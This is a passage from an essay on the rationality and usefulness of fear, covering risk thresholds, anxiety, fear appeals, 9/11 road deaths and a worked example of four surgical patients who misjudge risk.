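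Probability neglect, the insensitivity of people's feelings to probability, does not show that a particular fear of a real danger is too strong. Suppose the woman would be just as frightened whether the operation killed one patient in five or one in five thousand. Her fear could be too strong, too weak or, by luck, proportionate to the actual risk. But the strength of her fear would give her no reason to believe one figure over the other.

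### When the fear is right and the judgement is wrong

In the cases so far, the judgement was correct and the fear excessive, but a conflict between the two does not show which is wrong. Majeed describes a man on safari who sees a lion and wrongly judges that it is tame, but is afraid anyway. His fear serves its purpose, although he may well think he is being ridiculous. If he meets the requirement to revise either his fear or his judgement by revising his fear, he will be more coherent but also in more danger.

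Whether his fear is also warranted depends on his evidence. If the usually reliable guide has told him the lion is tame, and nothing about the animal suggests otherwise, then his judgement is the rational one and his fear is right by luck, as the woman's fear of the rubber snake would be if somebody had replaced it with a real one. But perhaps the lion has lowered its head and started to creep towards him, and he has reacted to this without consciously noticing it. Then his evidence includes something his judgement left out, and it supports his fear better than his judgement.

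Such cases are plausible. Loewenstein and colleagues quote research suggesting that when people are concentrating on something else, the cortex may filter out a threat while the faster pathway still carries information about it to the amygdala. A person can then be afraid of something before she can say what it is.

The same can happen when the disagreement is one of degree. A woman who has just moved to the lake plans to skate across it every day for a hundred days. She has good evidence that the chance of falling through is one in a thousand each time, so she judges the danger trivial and is annoyed that she feels uneasy. But over a hundred independent crossings, her chance of falling through at least once is nearly one in ten. Her unease fits her plan better than her judgement does, though she could learn this only by doing the arithmetic.

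Someone whose fear and judgement disagree therefore has a reason to reconsider the risk, but not always a reason to side with either. If the countdown experiments are a fair guide, fear tracks whether harm is possible better than it tracks how likely harm is. The man on safari should take his fear seriously, because the question is whether the lion is dangerous at all, and he can see the lion. Grace already knows that planes can crash. She needs to know how often they do, and her fear is a poor measure of that.

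## When does fear serve the person who feels it?

A fear can be useful even when it doesn't match the size of the danger. People put up with a smoke alarm that goes off whenever they burn toast because it might one day wake them in a burning house. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse argues that natural selection shaped fear in a similar way. Judging a fear by its usefulness means comparing the harm it does with the harm it prevents, and its accuracy matters only so far as it affects that comparison.

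### How many false alarms are too many?

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, imagines someone who hears a noise that a lion might have made. She can run or stay where she is. Running costs her some energy, C, whether or not there is a lion. Staying costs nothing if there is no lion, but does her a much greater harm, H, if there is one. Call the probability of a lion p, and assume for now that running protects her completely. Her average costs are:

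- running: C
- staying: p × H

Running is the better choice when p × H is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/H. If C is 1 and H is 100, she should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. Nesse's figures of 100 calories for running and 10,000 for an attack give the same threshold.

Suppose she hears a hundred noises and each has a 2% chance of being a lion. If she runs from all of them, she loses 100 units. If she ignores them all, she loses 200 on average, because on average two will be lions. She does better to run every time, even though about 98 of her alarms are false. If the chance is 1%, she loses the same amount on average either way, and about 99 alarms in 100 are false. Below 1%, she does better to ignore the noises.

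Nesse concludes from the example that 99% of responses will be false alarms and that this is normal, but the 99% figure holds only for noises right at the threshold. If half the noises she runs from have a 1% chance of being a lion and the other half have a 50% chance, about three quarters of her alarms will be false. The right number of false alarms depends on what she hears and how well she can tell a lion from the wind. As Nesse notes, better information allows fewer false alarms without loss of safety.

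Running may not protect her completely. In *What's Your Law?*, Nesse (2004) gives the more general rule that a defence is worth using whenever using it is less bad than the harm it can be expected to prevent. If running only reduces the harm of meeting a lion from 100 to 50, the threshold rises from 1% to 2%. If running makes no difference, no probability is high enough to justify it. People are often frightened of things they can do nothing about, and the principle does not justify those fears when each is considered on its own.

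Nesse's second rule covers defences that come in degrees, such as fever and pain. The best level minimizes the sum of the harm the defence itself does and the harm that remains. Suppose a skater can drill test holes before she crosses a lake, and drilling each hole is as bad for her as 1 unit of harm. Her expected harm from the crossing is 10 with no holes, 4 with one, 2 with two and 1.5 with three. Including the drilling, the totals are 10, 5, 4 and 4.5, so she should drill two holes. A third would reduce her expected harm from the crossing by only 0.5, while drilling it would add 1.

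### A useful disposition can produce a mistaken fear

If Nesse is right, someone who often jumps at harmless noises may have nothing wrong with her. Her disposition to be afraid can be good even though most of the fears it produces are false alarms. But a fear is still unfitting if the noise was only a branch, though it may be warranted, like fear of the replica shark.

The threshold also depends on how much running harms her, which has nothing to do with lions. If she sprains her ankle, so that running does her 30 units of harm instead of 1, she should run only when the chance of a lion is above 30%. The lions are as dangerous as before, so the formula can't be measuring how much fear a noise merits. How much running harms her is the wrong kind of reason for thinking a noise more or less dangerous, though it is an excellent reason to run or to stay.

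A disposition that natural selection favoured need not be useful to the person who has it. Nesse's calculation concerns evolutionary fitness, meaning survival and reproduction, not whether an emotion is fitting. A tendency to worry could have helped someone's ancestors leave more descendants and still make her miserable. The calculation is in calories, so it leaves out her misery. She might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of an early death in exchange for a calmer life.

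The principle also justifies a brief alarm much better than a long one. Fleeing before she has looked properly may be sensible because looking takes time. An hour of terror after she has found the branch does her more harm and prevents nothing. Grace's two hours of fear on each flight are more like that hour of terror, since she has already looked at the figures and cannot make the plane safer.

Nesse concludes that if most alarms are false, doctors can often block a defensive response, such as anxiety or a cough, without doing harm. But they occasionally block one that the patient needed, as when someone takes too much cough medicine after surgery and gets pneumonia. Marks and Nesse argued in the 1990s that having too little anxiety might itself be a disorder, and that a drug that eliminated all defensive anxiety could do harm as well as good. These points count against the idea that less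 fear is always better, but they support keeping the capacity for fear, not any particular amount of it.

### Anxiety that can do nothing

Fritz argues that a great deal of fitting anxiety is bad for the person who feels it. In a case called High-Stakes Surgery, someone you love has just had an operation and is now either healthy and happy or seriously and irreparably harmed, with equal probability. Nobody can change the result, and you can't learn it for the next five minutes. Anxiety is fitting given your evidence, but it is unpleasant and can't help you or the patient.

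Fritz accepts that anxiety is often useful. An anxious person tends to gather information, think things over and take more account of risks when making decisions. Someone who worries that she left the stove on may go back and check. Someone who worries about a stock market crash can't prevent it, but she can spread her investments. Fritz considers such cases exceptions, because most of the bad possibilities people hear about are irrelevant to any decision they will make. Someone watching a hostage negotiation on television might conceivably think of exactly the right thing to say and the right person to ring, but Fritz says the chance is far too small to make even slight distress worthwhile.

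This reply can be consistent with Nesse's formula, even though the formula sometimes justifies acting on small probabilities. Suppose the viewer's distress does 1 unit of harm, saving the hostages would do 10,000 units of good, and the distress has a one in a million chance of leading to their rescue. The expected benefit is then 0.01 units, a hundredth of the harm.

Fitting anxiety may be good for people even when it achieves nothing, because it is a way of being in touch with reality. Fritz tests this idea with sadness. Suppose you have just read a book about historical atrocities, and you could distract yourself in a way that ends your sadness sooner than is fitting but lets you remember everything you learned. Fritz grants that staying sad may be good for you in some way, but thinks you would need a masochistic view of well-being to hold that this outweighs feeling better. You would still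 know about the atrocities, and you could respond to some other part of reality with a more pleasant emotion.

Anxiety might also serve you because a good person would feel it, and being good is good for you. Fritz imagines that while you wait for the result of the surgery, somebody injects you with a drug that temporarily removes all anxiety. You would not become a worse person or care any less about the patient. Anxiety is normally a sign of caring, but you can care without it. Fritz adds that even the best people have limited attention, so we shouldn't expect them to be anxious about everything that merits anxiety.

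The philosopher Charlie Kurth's account of anxiety could remove much of the conflict. Kurth holds that anxiety is fitting only if the person has reason to look into the threat further and take steps to reduce her exposure to it. Useless anxiety would then rarely be fitting. Fritz objects that whether anxiety helps with a decision looks like the wrong kind of reason for calling it fitting. Anxiety also seems clearly fitting in High-Stakes Surgery, where there are no steps to take. This second objection is hard to answer, because few people would tell a man in the hospital corridor that his anxiety became a mistake when the surgeons finished.

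Fritz concludes only that people would be worse off if they felt *all* the anxiety that is fitting. They could still be better off for feeling a good deal of it. Much also depends on the wait being five minutes. If the result were a day away, anxiety might lead you to find out what care the patient could need, or to ask a relative to stay with you. Fritz allows for benefits like these, but imagined cases cannot settle how common they are.

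When fit and self-interest conflict, Fritz does not say which people should follow. One option, which Fritz takes from Barry Maguire and Jack Woods, is that standards of fit have no real authority over what people should do, so people should follow self-interest whenever the two seem to conflict. You could then distract yourself in the corridor without having to believe that there was nothing to be anxious about.

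### Would people be better off fearless?

The ancient Stoics thought that people should try to live without fear. Paytas (2021) defends a version of this view in *Be Not Afraid*, arguing that the best trait to show in the face of danger is fearlessness rather than courage. The argument relies on an unusual definition of fear.

Paytas describes two boxers whose hearts are racing before a title fight. The challenger knows the fight will hurt but does not want to be anywhere else. The champion keeps imagining her own humiliation and considers faking an injury. Only the champion is afraid, so a racing heart is not enough for fear. A wish to avoid the danger is not enough either. Suppose a stranger in a pub challenges the former heavyweight champion Lennox Lewis to a fight, and Lewis leaves because he sees nothing to gain from fighting. If he would have fought without hesitation had he thought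 it right, he was not afraid of the stranger.

Paytas therefore defines fear as bodily arousal together with an urge to avoid the danger. The urge must be one that would not disappear immediately if the person judged that she ought to face the danger, though she need not make that judgement. A surfer who swims away from a shark is doing exactly what she should, but she is still afraid if she would feel the urge to swim away even after deciding to go back for a child.

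Fear of this kind makes people less reliable. However good someone is at overcoming it, she may sometimes fail, and the struggle uses energy that she needs for dealing with the danger. Paytas also thinks that conflict between a person's urges and her judgement is bad in itself, and that being prone to fear shows that she values her own safety too highly. To the usual defence that fear helps people escape, Paytas replies that the challenger gets the same surge of adrenaline without any urge to avoid the fight. A person can also see how dangerous something is without being afraid of it, so a fear isn't good to have just because it fits its object. Envy of a colleague's promotion may be fitting too, but Paytas thinks a better person would be pleased for the colleague.

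Paytas admits that complete fearlessness is nearly impossible for ordinary people, but thinks an ideal only has to be something they can approach. Paytas suggests methods such as practising with controlled dangers and vividly imagining losses in advance.

Paytas's argument is less radical than its title suggests, because the fearless person it describes keeps most of what Nesse thinks natural selection favoured. Her heart pounds, she notices the danger, and she may want to run. She loses only the part of the urge that resists her better judgement. Paytas also sets aside fear for other people, so someone waiting for news in High-Stakes Surgery may be anxious without being afraid in Paytas's sense.

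But the part she loses is sometimes the useful part, as it is for Majeed's man on safari, who wrongly judges that the lion is tame. People who have been drinking, or whose friends are all out on the ice, often judge dangers badly. A fear that does not yield at once to their judgement can give them a second warning. Whether such a fear is worth having depends on how often it catches a mistake. If it resists good and bad judgements equally, it would be a nuisance most of the time, which is roughly Paytas's complaint.

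The charge that fear reveals bad values is weaker. If Griffiths is right that some fear is automatic, an urge to flee may reveal very little about what someone values. When a firefighter feels that urge and enters the building anyway, her action is better evidence of her values than the urge is.

### A comforting belief about a dangerous job

Paytas wants people to see danger accurately and stay calm. The economists George Akerlof and William Dickens considered what happens when people can't do both. Their 1982 paper, *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance*, models workers in a dangerous job. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding ideas that clash, such as "I am a sensible person" and "I chose a job that could kill me". Akerlof and Dickens assume that people care about what they believe as well as what happens to them, have some control over their beliefs, and tend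 to keep a belief once they have adopted it.

The workers begin with accurate information about the risk. In the first period, no protection is available, so anyone who keeps the accurate belief lives with the fear. In the second period, safety equipment becomes available to buy. A worker buys it only if she believes the risk is high enough to justify the price.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong. In the second year a worker has a 10% chance of an accident that would cost her 100 units, so her expected harm is 10. Equipment that costs 6 units would prevent the accident entirely. Believing the true figure costs her 8 units of fear during the first year, and lower estimates cost proportionately less. She will buy the equipment only if she thinks the risk is above 6%, because at 6% the expected harm equals the price. Her options cost:

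- believing 10% and buying the equipment: 8 + 6 = 14
- believing just over 6% and buying it: 4.8 + 6 = 10.8
- believing 0% and not buying it: 0 + 10 = 10

She loses the fewest units by believing that there is no risk. When the equipment arrives, she turns it down because she thinks she doesn't need it, even though it would save her 10 units and cost 6.

Epistemic and instrumental rationality differ at two points in this case. The worker's belief that the job is safe is epistemically irrational, because she had good evidence that it wasn't. But talking herself into it served her goals, because the fear it spared her outweighed the protection she lost. A year later, refusing the equipment is instrumentally rational given her belief, and it is also a serious mistake. Kelly's athlete would be in a similar position if she hired a flattering coach.

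She would choose differently if an accurate belief caused her 5 units of fear instead of 8. Believing the risk was just over 6% would then cause 3 units, and her total with the equipment would be 9, which is less than 10. She would still underestimate the risk, but only as far as she could without giving up the protection.

The model also provides an argument for safety laws. If a law required everyone to use the equipment, the worker could keep her comforting belief and pay only 6 units in total, though she might complain because she would think the rule pointless. Her total would also be 6 if she could believe the true figure without being frightened, because she would then buy the equipment by choice. The conflict arises because the model assumes that an accurate belief about a danger causes fear.

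Dickens (1986), in *Crime and Punishment Again*, applied the same approach to criminal behaviour. But applying the model to actual workers requires evidence that they deny risks. Viscusi and O'Connor (1984), in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling*, cite earlier work by Viscusi which found that workers in more dangerous industries saw their jobs as more dangerous, and that those who recognised a risk were paid extra for it. This counts against the idea that workers in dangerous jobs generally believe they are safe, but it does not rule out milder self-deception. If the true risks in three industries were 2, 4 and 6 in 1,000 and the workers in each believed the risk was half the true figure, their estimates would rise in proportion to the true risks but would all be too low.

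### Worry about crime

Few researchers have studied whether fear benefits the people who feel it, but some criminologists have. In *Functional fear and public insecurities about crime*, Jackson and Gray (2010) surveyed people in London about their worry. They counted worry as functional, rather than damaging, if the person took precautions and felt safer as a result, and if neither the worry nor the precautions reduced her quality of life. About a quarter of those who said they were worried about crime met these conditions.

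Lee, Jackson and Ellis (2020), in *Functional and Dysfunctional Fear of Crime in Inner Sydney*, repeated the exercise in a telephone survey of 409 randomly selected residents. The survey asked whether they had worried in the past year about burglary, or about being harassed, physically assaulted or sexually assaulted in public. Their answers put them in these groups:

| Group | People | Share of sample |
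|---|---|---|
| Unworried | 211 | 52% |
| Functional worry | 26 | 6% |
| Dysfunctional worry, once a month or less | 86 | 21% |
| Dysfunctional worry, more than once a month and up to once a week | 39 | 10% |
| Dysfunctional worry, more than once a week | 47 | 12% |

On these figures, 13% of the worried (26 of 198 people) had functional worry, about half the proportion in London. The article's text gives 44%, but that does not match its own counts, which add up to the full sample.

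Even the lower figure does not show that worry harmed everyone else. The dysfunctional group includes everyone who worried and failed at least one of the conditions, so it would include someone who worried once, did nothing about it and forgot it. The results also depend on how much lost quality of life counts as harm. When asked how much worry about crime reduced their quality of life, 52% of all respondents answered "not at all" and 31% "a little". Fear looks much more benign if "a little" is counted as harmless than if it is counted as harm.

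A precaution can also make someone feel safer without making them safer. The precautions in the Sydney survey included avoiding certain streets or public transport at night and carrying some means of self-defence. People reported how much safer these measures made them feel, so their answers can't show whether the measures reduced crime. A woman who sleeps better after buying a useless alarm has benefited from it, even though it doesn't protect her.

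In the Sydney figures, 287 people had taken some precaution, but only about 198 had worried. So at least 89 people took precautions in a year when they reported no worry about any of the four crimes. Some may have been calm because their precautions were working, and others may have forgotten a worry. But many people seem to avoid a dark street much as they look both ways before crossing a road, without feeling anything in particular. Such caution has the benefits that defenders of fear attribute to fear, but does not require being afraid.

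The survey also suggests that people with more reason to worry do not necessarily worry more usefully. After adjusting for other factors, Lee and colleagues estimated that someone who had been a victim of one of these crimes in the past year had a 17% chance of being in the group with the most frequent dysfunctional worry, compared with 4% for someone who had not. The chance of having functional worry was only slightly higher for victims, at 9% compared with 6%. If having been a victim is evidence that one may be a victim again, many of those who worry most have better grounds for it than their neighbours but benefit little from worrying.

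### Does frightening people change what they do?

Health campaigns often use fear appeals, messages that describe a danger in frightening terms and recommend a way to avoid it. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Critics say that fear appeals make people defensive, so that a frightened smoker stops listening instead of quitting.

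In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues published the largest review of the evidence up to that time. They combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared a group that received a fear appeal with a group that received a less frightening message or none. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, the fear appeals had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received one scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message also told people they could do something effective about the danger, and when it asked for a single action instead of a lasting change of habit. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals generally backfired.

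Individual messages can still backfire. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, intended to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Changes in attitude also don't always lead to action. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, 42 of them published since 2020, reports that fear appeals generally improved people's attitudes to vaccination and made them more likely to say they would get vaccinated. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a frightening message to a flipchart about tetanus did not increase vaccinations.

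These results are only indirect evidence about whether fear is useful. Tannenbaum and colleagues selected studies that varied how frightening the message was, which is different from how frightened the audience became. A frightening leaflet usually also contains more information about the danger, and readers may act on that information rather than out of fear. A campaign also counts as a success if people do what it recommends, even if some of them lose sleep for a month, and that harm would have to be subtracted from the benefits to the audience.

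Some of the benefit of fear may come after it has passed. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a review of experiments on road safety messages, discusses a proposal by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, who doubt that emotions usually cause behaviour directly and suggest that they give people feedback on what they have just done. For example, a driver overtakes on a dangerous bend, is badly frightened, and resolves not to do it again. She slows down at the next bend because of the rule she learned, perhaps with a faint trace of the old feeling. If they are right, one strong fear might lead to years of fairly calm caution, and studies that look only at what people do while they are afraid would miss most of the benefit.

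### Driving to avoid flying

Fear can also lead people to swap one danger for a greater one. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared fatal road accidents in the last three months of 2001 with those in the same months of earlier years. In 2004 he estimated that about 350 people had died because they drove instead of flying, more than died on board the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he extended the analysis to a full year and raised the estimate to about 1,500.

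Other researchers agreed that road deaths rose but disagreed about how much and why. In 2009, the economists Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon adjusted for factors such as the weather and the state of the economy, and concluded that as many as 2,300 deaths might be due to travellers' response to the attacks. In the same year, Jenny Su and colleagues argued that the increase was concentrated in the Northeast, close to the attacks. They thought stress had made people drive worse, and pointed to a rise in citations for alcohol and drugs in fatal accidents there. In 2012, Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer replied by comparing individual states. They found that driving had increased near New York, but also where more major roads and more cars per person made it easy to drive more. They also found that deaths rose most where driving had increased most.

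Each of these estimates depends on a guess about how many people would have died on the road without the attacks, not on a count of people known to have cancelled a flight and died driving. Because the guesses differ, the totals range from hundreds to thousands. Some travellers may also have driven to avoid the new airport security queues rather than out of fear. Still, fear of flying plausibly increased road deaths, since driving a long distance is much more dangerous than flying it.

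The dispute over the cause matters for judging fear. On Gigerenzer's account, people died because of a decision that fear led them to make. If they had been just as frightened but had stayed at home or taken a train, they would have suffered only an unpleasant few weeks. Su and colleagues attribute some of the harm to the emotional state itself, because people under stress drove badly wherever they were going. Better advice about transport would have prevented the first kind of death but not the second.

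Some fear of flying may have been reasonable on the evidence in October 2001, when nobody knew whether there would be more attacks. The road deaths do not show that this fear was unwarranted, but driving a thousand miles could still have been a bad response to the fear.

To judge whether a fear is useful, we have to compare what the frightened person does with what she would have done if she had been calm. Suppose the woman whose operation kills one patient in fifty is frightened enough to ask about other surgeons, and finds one whose patients die half as often. Her fear has reduced her risk from 2% to 1%, which is worth a great deal of discomfort. If she would have asked anyway, or if her brother had already made the calls, the fear only added discomfort. And once she has chosen the surgeon and asked all her questions, lying awake for three more weeks won't reduce the risk.

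## How can a mistaken belief be told apart from an excessive reaction?

A surgeon offers four people the same operation, which kills one patient in 1,000. Refusing it is more dangerous, because one untreated patient in 50 dies of the condition within a year.

Ann thinks the operation kills one patient in ten, because a stranger said so in an angry post online. She is terrified, as most people would be at those odds, and refuses the operation. Ben (not the Ben in the lake example) has read the hospital's figures, which put the risk at one in 1,000. He accepts them, but he is overwhelmed. He can't sleep, he stops listening when anyone mentions the operation, and he refuses it too. Cara has read the same figures. She is uneasy, and asks how often the surgeon does this operation and whether her asthma changes the odds. Dev also puts the risk at one in 1,000, but only because it was the first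 number that came into his head. He is as uneasy as Cara, and both of them agree to the operation.

A nurse who saw only their faces and their consent forms would group Ann with Ben and Cara with Dev. Of 1,000 people in their position, about one would die if they all had the operation, and about 20 would die if they all refused. By refusing, Ann and Ben are both taking a risk about 20 times larger than they need to, but for different reasons.

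Given what Ann believes, refusing is sensible, since one in ten is five times as great a risk as one in 50. Her terror also fits the danger she thinks she is in. Her mistake is believing the stranger, which makes her fear both unwarranted and far stronger than the real danger merits. Ben believes what he should, but his fear is disproportionate, and if he wants to live, his refusal defeats his own purpose. These two faults are separate, since if he had been just as frightened but had gone ahead, only his fear would be open to criticism.

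| Person | Estimate and grounds | Charge | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 in 10, from a stranger's post | Her belief is epistemically irrational and her fear is unwarranted | The true figure, and an explanation of where it comes from |
| Ben | 1 in 1,000, from hospital figures | His fear is disproportionate and his refusal is instrumentally irrational | Help with the fear, such as a sedative, a companion or therapy |
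| Cara | 1 in 1,000, from hospital figures | None | Answers to her questions |
| Dev | 1 in 1,000, from a guess | His belief is true but epistemically irrational, and his fear is the right size by luck | The hospital's figures, although they won't change his estimate |

Dev's fault does no harm on the day of the operation. But unlike Cara, he would have no reason to trust his own number over the stranger's if he came across the stranger's post the night before.

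### Asking for the number

A doctor can tell Ann from Ben by asking how likely they think they are to die. The doctor needs to ask for a number, such as how many of 1,000 patients die in this operation, because both might otherwise answer "It's very risky." Ann will say 100 and Ben will say one. Dev will give the same number as Cara, so the doctor also has to ask where the number came from.

People seldom volunteer this information. In *Reasons for Fear*, Díaz and Tappolet searched a collection of American English of more than a billion words for explanations of fear. They found 630 passages in which "because" came soon after "afraid of". Only 12 of these, or 1.9%, then mentioned danger, threat, risk or harm. Other people gave plainer facts, such as that fire can kill you. Ann and Ben might both say they are afraid because people die in this operation, which is true but doesn't reveal either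 person's estimate.

A direct answer can mislead too. Ann may have read the hospital's leaflet and give Ben's answer, "one in 1,000", to please the doctor, while privately believing that the hospital hides its deaths. The doctor can check by asking her something that depends on the number, such as how many patients have died. If the hospital has done this operation 2,000 times, she should expect about two deaths if she accepts its figure, and about 200 if she still believes the stranger. Ben, asked to explain a fear that embarrasses him, may say what Ann believes, that the operation must be more dangerous than the doctors admit, although he had never thought so before.

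### Correcting it and waiting

Suppose the doctor shows Ann the hospital's records and she accepts them. If her terror shrinks to something like Cara's unease, her mistaken belief was keeping it going. If she is still terrified, her reaction is also excessive, like Ben's.

Her decision may change before her fear does. Refusing makes sense to her only while she thinks the operation's risk is above one in 50. If the records lower her estimate only to one in 100, she has good reason to agree, even though that estimate is still ten times too high. A doctor can therefore get her consent without fully correcting her belief.

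Feelings can take a while to change after news, so a racing heart ten minutes later shows little, and asking again the next day is more informative. Even if the fear subsides, the figure may not be the reason. The doctor who brought the records probably also sat down, spoke calmly and stayed for half an hour, which might have helped Ben just as much. A better test would change one thing at a time, by keeping Ann company before anyone mentions the odds. If she calms down at that point, her estimate was not the only cause of her fear. Hospitals are unlikely to run this test on every patient, but a relative at the bedside may notice whether the company or the figure made the difference.

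Even if correcting Ann's belief clearly relieves her fear, the belief may not have started it. She may have been frightened first and believed the post because it agreed with how she felt. Correcting the belief could still help if it had kept her frightened.

### Comparing risks and looking at results

Another way to examine Ben's fear is to compare it with his reaction to other risks. Such comparisons are often disputable because the dangers differ in many ways, but Ben's two options allow an unusually good comparison because both carry a risk of his own death. He is terrified of the one-in-1,000 risk and fairly calm about the one-in-50 risk.

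He might reply that the deaths are different. The operation would kill him on Tuesday, unconscious and among strangers, while the condition would probably leave him some months at home. That is a reasonable thing to care about, but it would have to count for a great deal. If death in the operation is as bad for him as O units of harm, and death from the condition as bad as C units, the expected harms are:

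- having the operation: 0.001 × O
- refusing it: 0.02 × C

Refusing does less expected harm only if O is more than 20 times C. A man who thinks it twice as bad to die on Tuesday as to die next spring should still have the operation. If he mainly wants to attend his daughter's wedding next month, he could ask to have the operation afterwards.

The doctor can also ask what Ben would advise a friend with the same condition and figures. If he would tell the friend to go ahead, his own refusal probably comes from fear rather than from his values. If he would tell the friend to refuse, the doctor should find out why before calling him irrational, since he may have religious objections that nobody has asked about. The test is imperfect because Ben may advise the friend differently if he knows that the friend has different goals.

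The behaviour a fear leads to is easier to observe. Cara's fear looks useful by this measure, because her question about asthma might prompt the anaesthetist to change the plan. But behaviour can't distinguish Ann from Ben, since both have refused the operation. The outcome is no guide either. Ben will probably survive the year without the operation, and Cara has a one in 1,000 chance of dying from it even though her decision to have it is a good one.

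Most frightened people don't fit neatly into one of these four cases. A patient might overestimate the risk of an operation and also overreact to her own estimate. For example, she might believe that it kills one in 100 patients but react as though it killed one in two. Giving her the right figure corrects the first mistake, and any remaining fear gives some idea of the second.

### When fear changes the estimate

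Estimates of risk can cause fear, but psychologists have found evidence that fear also affects estimates. Ann's estimate of one in ten may therefore be partly a result of her fear, which makes these tests less trustworthy.

The best-known evidence comes from *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), in which Lerner and Keltner compared fear with anger in four studies. They predicted that the two emotions, though both unpleasant, would have opposite effects on people's expectations about the future, because frightened people tend to see events as uncertain and beyond their control, while angry people tend to see them as certain and controllable. In the second study, 601 people rated their chances of experiencing various life events. People who were generally more fearful gave more pessimistic estimates, while those who were generally angrier gave more optimistic ones. The link between a fearful temperament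 and pessimism could have some other cause, but the researchers found the same pattern in the fourth study, when they induced fear or anger.

Lerner and colleagues tested a national sample of 973 Americans after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* reports that fear raised people's estimates of risk and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. This held both for emotions the researchers induced and for those people already felt.

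A large replication supports a link between fear and what people expect, but not between fear and what they choose. In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated the first three studies of 2001 with 780 Americans. More fearful people were again less optimistic about their futures. The correlation was −0.39, so differences in fearfulness could account for about 15% of the variation in optimism. The correlation was weaker but still present after adjusting for anger and happiness, and it held for both good and bad events. Contrary to the theory, angrier people were more pessimistic about bad events, not less. Fearful people were no more cautious than others when choosing between a safe and a risky response to an imaginary pandemic, although the original study had found that they were.

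The replication by Lu and colleagues does not establish that the fear came before the pessimism, because it left out the fourth study, in which the original researchers had induced the emotions. Fearful people may also have more to be pessimistic about. A pessimistic estimate isn't necessarily mistaken, either. On average, participants rated themselves less likely than other people to suffer bad events, so some of the fearful ones may have been more realistic.

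*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 68 samples totalling 9,544 people. Some studies measured cautious choices and others measured estimates of risk. The overall correlation between fear and caution was 0.22, which is small to moderate. It averaged only 0.15 in studies that induced fear, and 0.33 in studies that compared people with and without anxiety disorders. Frightened people judged bad outcomes to be both more likely and worse, to about the same degree. Results varied widely between studies, and Wake and colleagues could explain only some of the variation.

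Effects of this size would not turn an estimate of one in 1,000 into one in ten. However, researchers often frightened their participants with pictures, music or film clips, which are far less frightening than an operation. The higher figure for people with anxiety disorders also suggests that very anxious patients' estimates call for particular caution, though it can't show whether anxiety caused those estimates.

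This is why it helps to ask Ann for her estimate more than once. If the stranger's post was the whole problem, her corrected estimate should stay at one in 1,000. If it rises again as the operation approaches, and she has learned nothing new, her fear is probably raising it. If a sedative or a good night's sleep lowers her estimate before anyone has shown her the records, then calming her, as one would calm Ben, has partly corrected her mistaken belief.

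### Can the fear itself be evidence?

Ann might deny that her fear has distorted anything. She might say that she can feel that the operation is dangerous, and that this feeling is part of her evidence.

Some philosophers would take this remark seriously, because they think that fear can make people aware of danger. Others, including Kevin Mulligan, Jean Moritz Müller and Olivier Massin, hold a reactive theory, on which fear is always a response to a danger that the person has already noticed. You see a tiger leaping at you, recognise without emotion that it is dangerous, and are afraid for that reason. The fear may make you run, but you can't learn anything new about the danger from it. On this theory, if Ann cites her fear as a reason for her estimate, she is counting the same evidence twice.

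Díaz and Tappolet accept that fear sometimes works like this, but not that it always does. Noticing that a tiger is about to attack may be enough to frighten you, and the fear may be how you first become aware of the danger. Reactive theorists reply that people who mention only the tiger's teeth are taking the danger for granted. Their evidence is that it sounds very odd to say you fear a dog because of its big sharp teeth, and then add that such teeth don't make it dangerous. Díaz and Tappolet think this sounds odd because the speaker has said that the dog is *not* dangerous, and it is hard to make sense of fearing something you regard as safe. But people can also be afraid before they have any opinion about the danger, and the odd sentence has no bearing on those cases.

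Díaz and Tappolet surveyed 51 people to test the reactive theorists' claim. Each person read two of three statements, which said there is reason to be afraid of a fast-approaching animal with big sharp teeth, of unhygienic street food that can cause food poisoning, or of a high and slippery cliff edge. People agreed with the statement in 87 of 102 cases. When asked why, they used a word such as "danger", "risk", "threat" or "harm" in only 25 of those 87 cases. More often they said they might fall, get sick or be attacked.

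Counting words is a rough way to find out what people have in mind. Someone who fears a cliff because she might fall has surely noticed that falling would be bad for her, whichever word she uses. Díaz and Tappolet answer that if words like "fall" already imply a judgement of danger, no evidence about language could count against the reactive theory. That is a fair complaint, because the theory's supporters rely on such evidence, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

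Even if fear can be evidence of danger, Ann's fear gives her little evidence about the risk of her operation. Fear of a tiger can reveal danger because it responds to the tiger's teeth and leap. Ann can see nothing from her hospital bed that varies with the operation's death rate. Her fear could, however, be responding to something about her surgeon, such as slurred speech that she hasn't consciously registered.

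Suppose one surgeon in 100 is unfit to operate, and patients are twice as likely to feel alarmed when they meet an unfit surgeon as when they meet a fit one. Of 10,000 patients, 100 meet an unfit surgeon and 9,900 a fit one. If 40% of the first group and 20% of the second feel alarmed, 40 of the 2,020 alarmed patients have met an unfit surgeon. Ann's alarm therefore raises the probability that her surgeon is unfit from 1% to about 2%. Suppose also that an unfit surgeon loses one patient in 20, and a fit one loses one in 1,000. Her risk of death from the operation would then be about one in 500, a tenth of the risk she runs by refusing it. Her fear gives her a reason to ask a nurse about the surgeon, but it is far too weak to support an estimate of one in ten. If she then realises that she had noticed the slurred speech, she should count the speech as evidence in place of the fear.

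### Where clinicians draw the line

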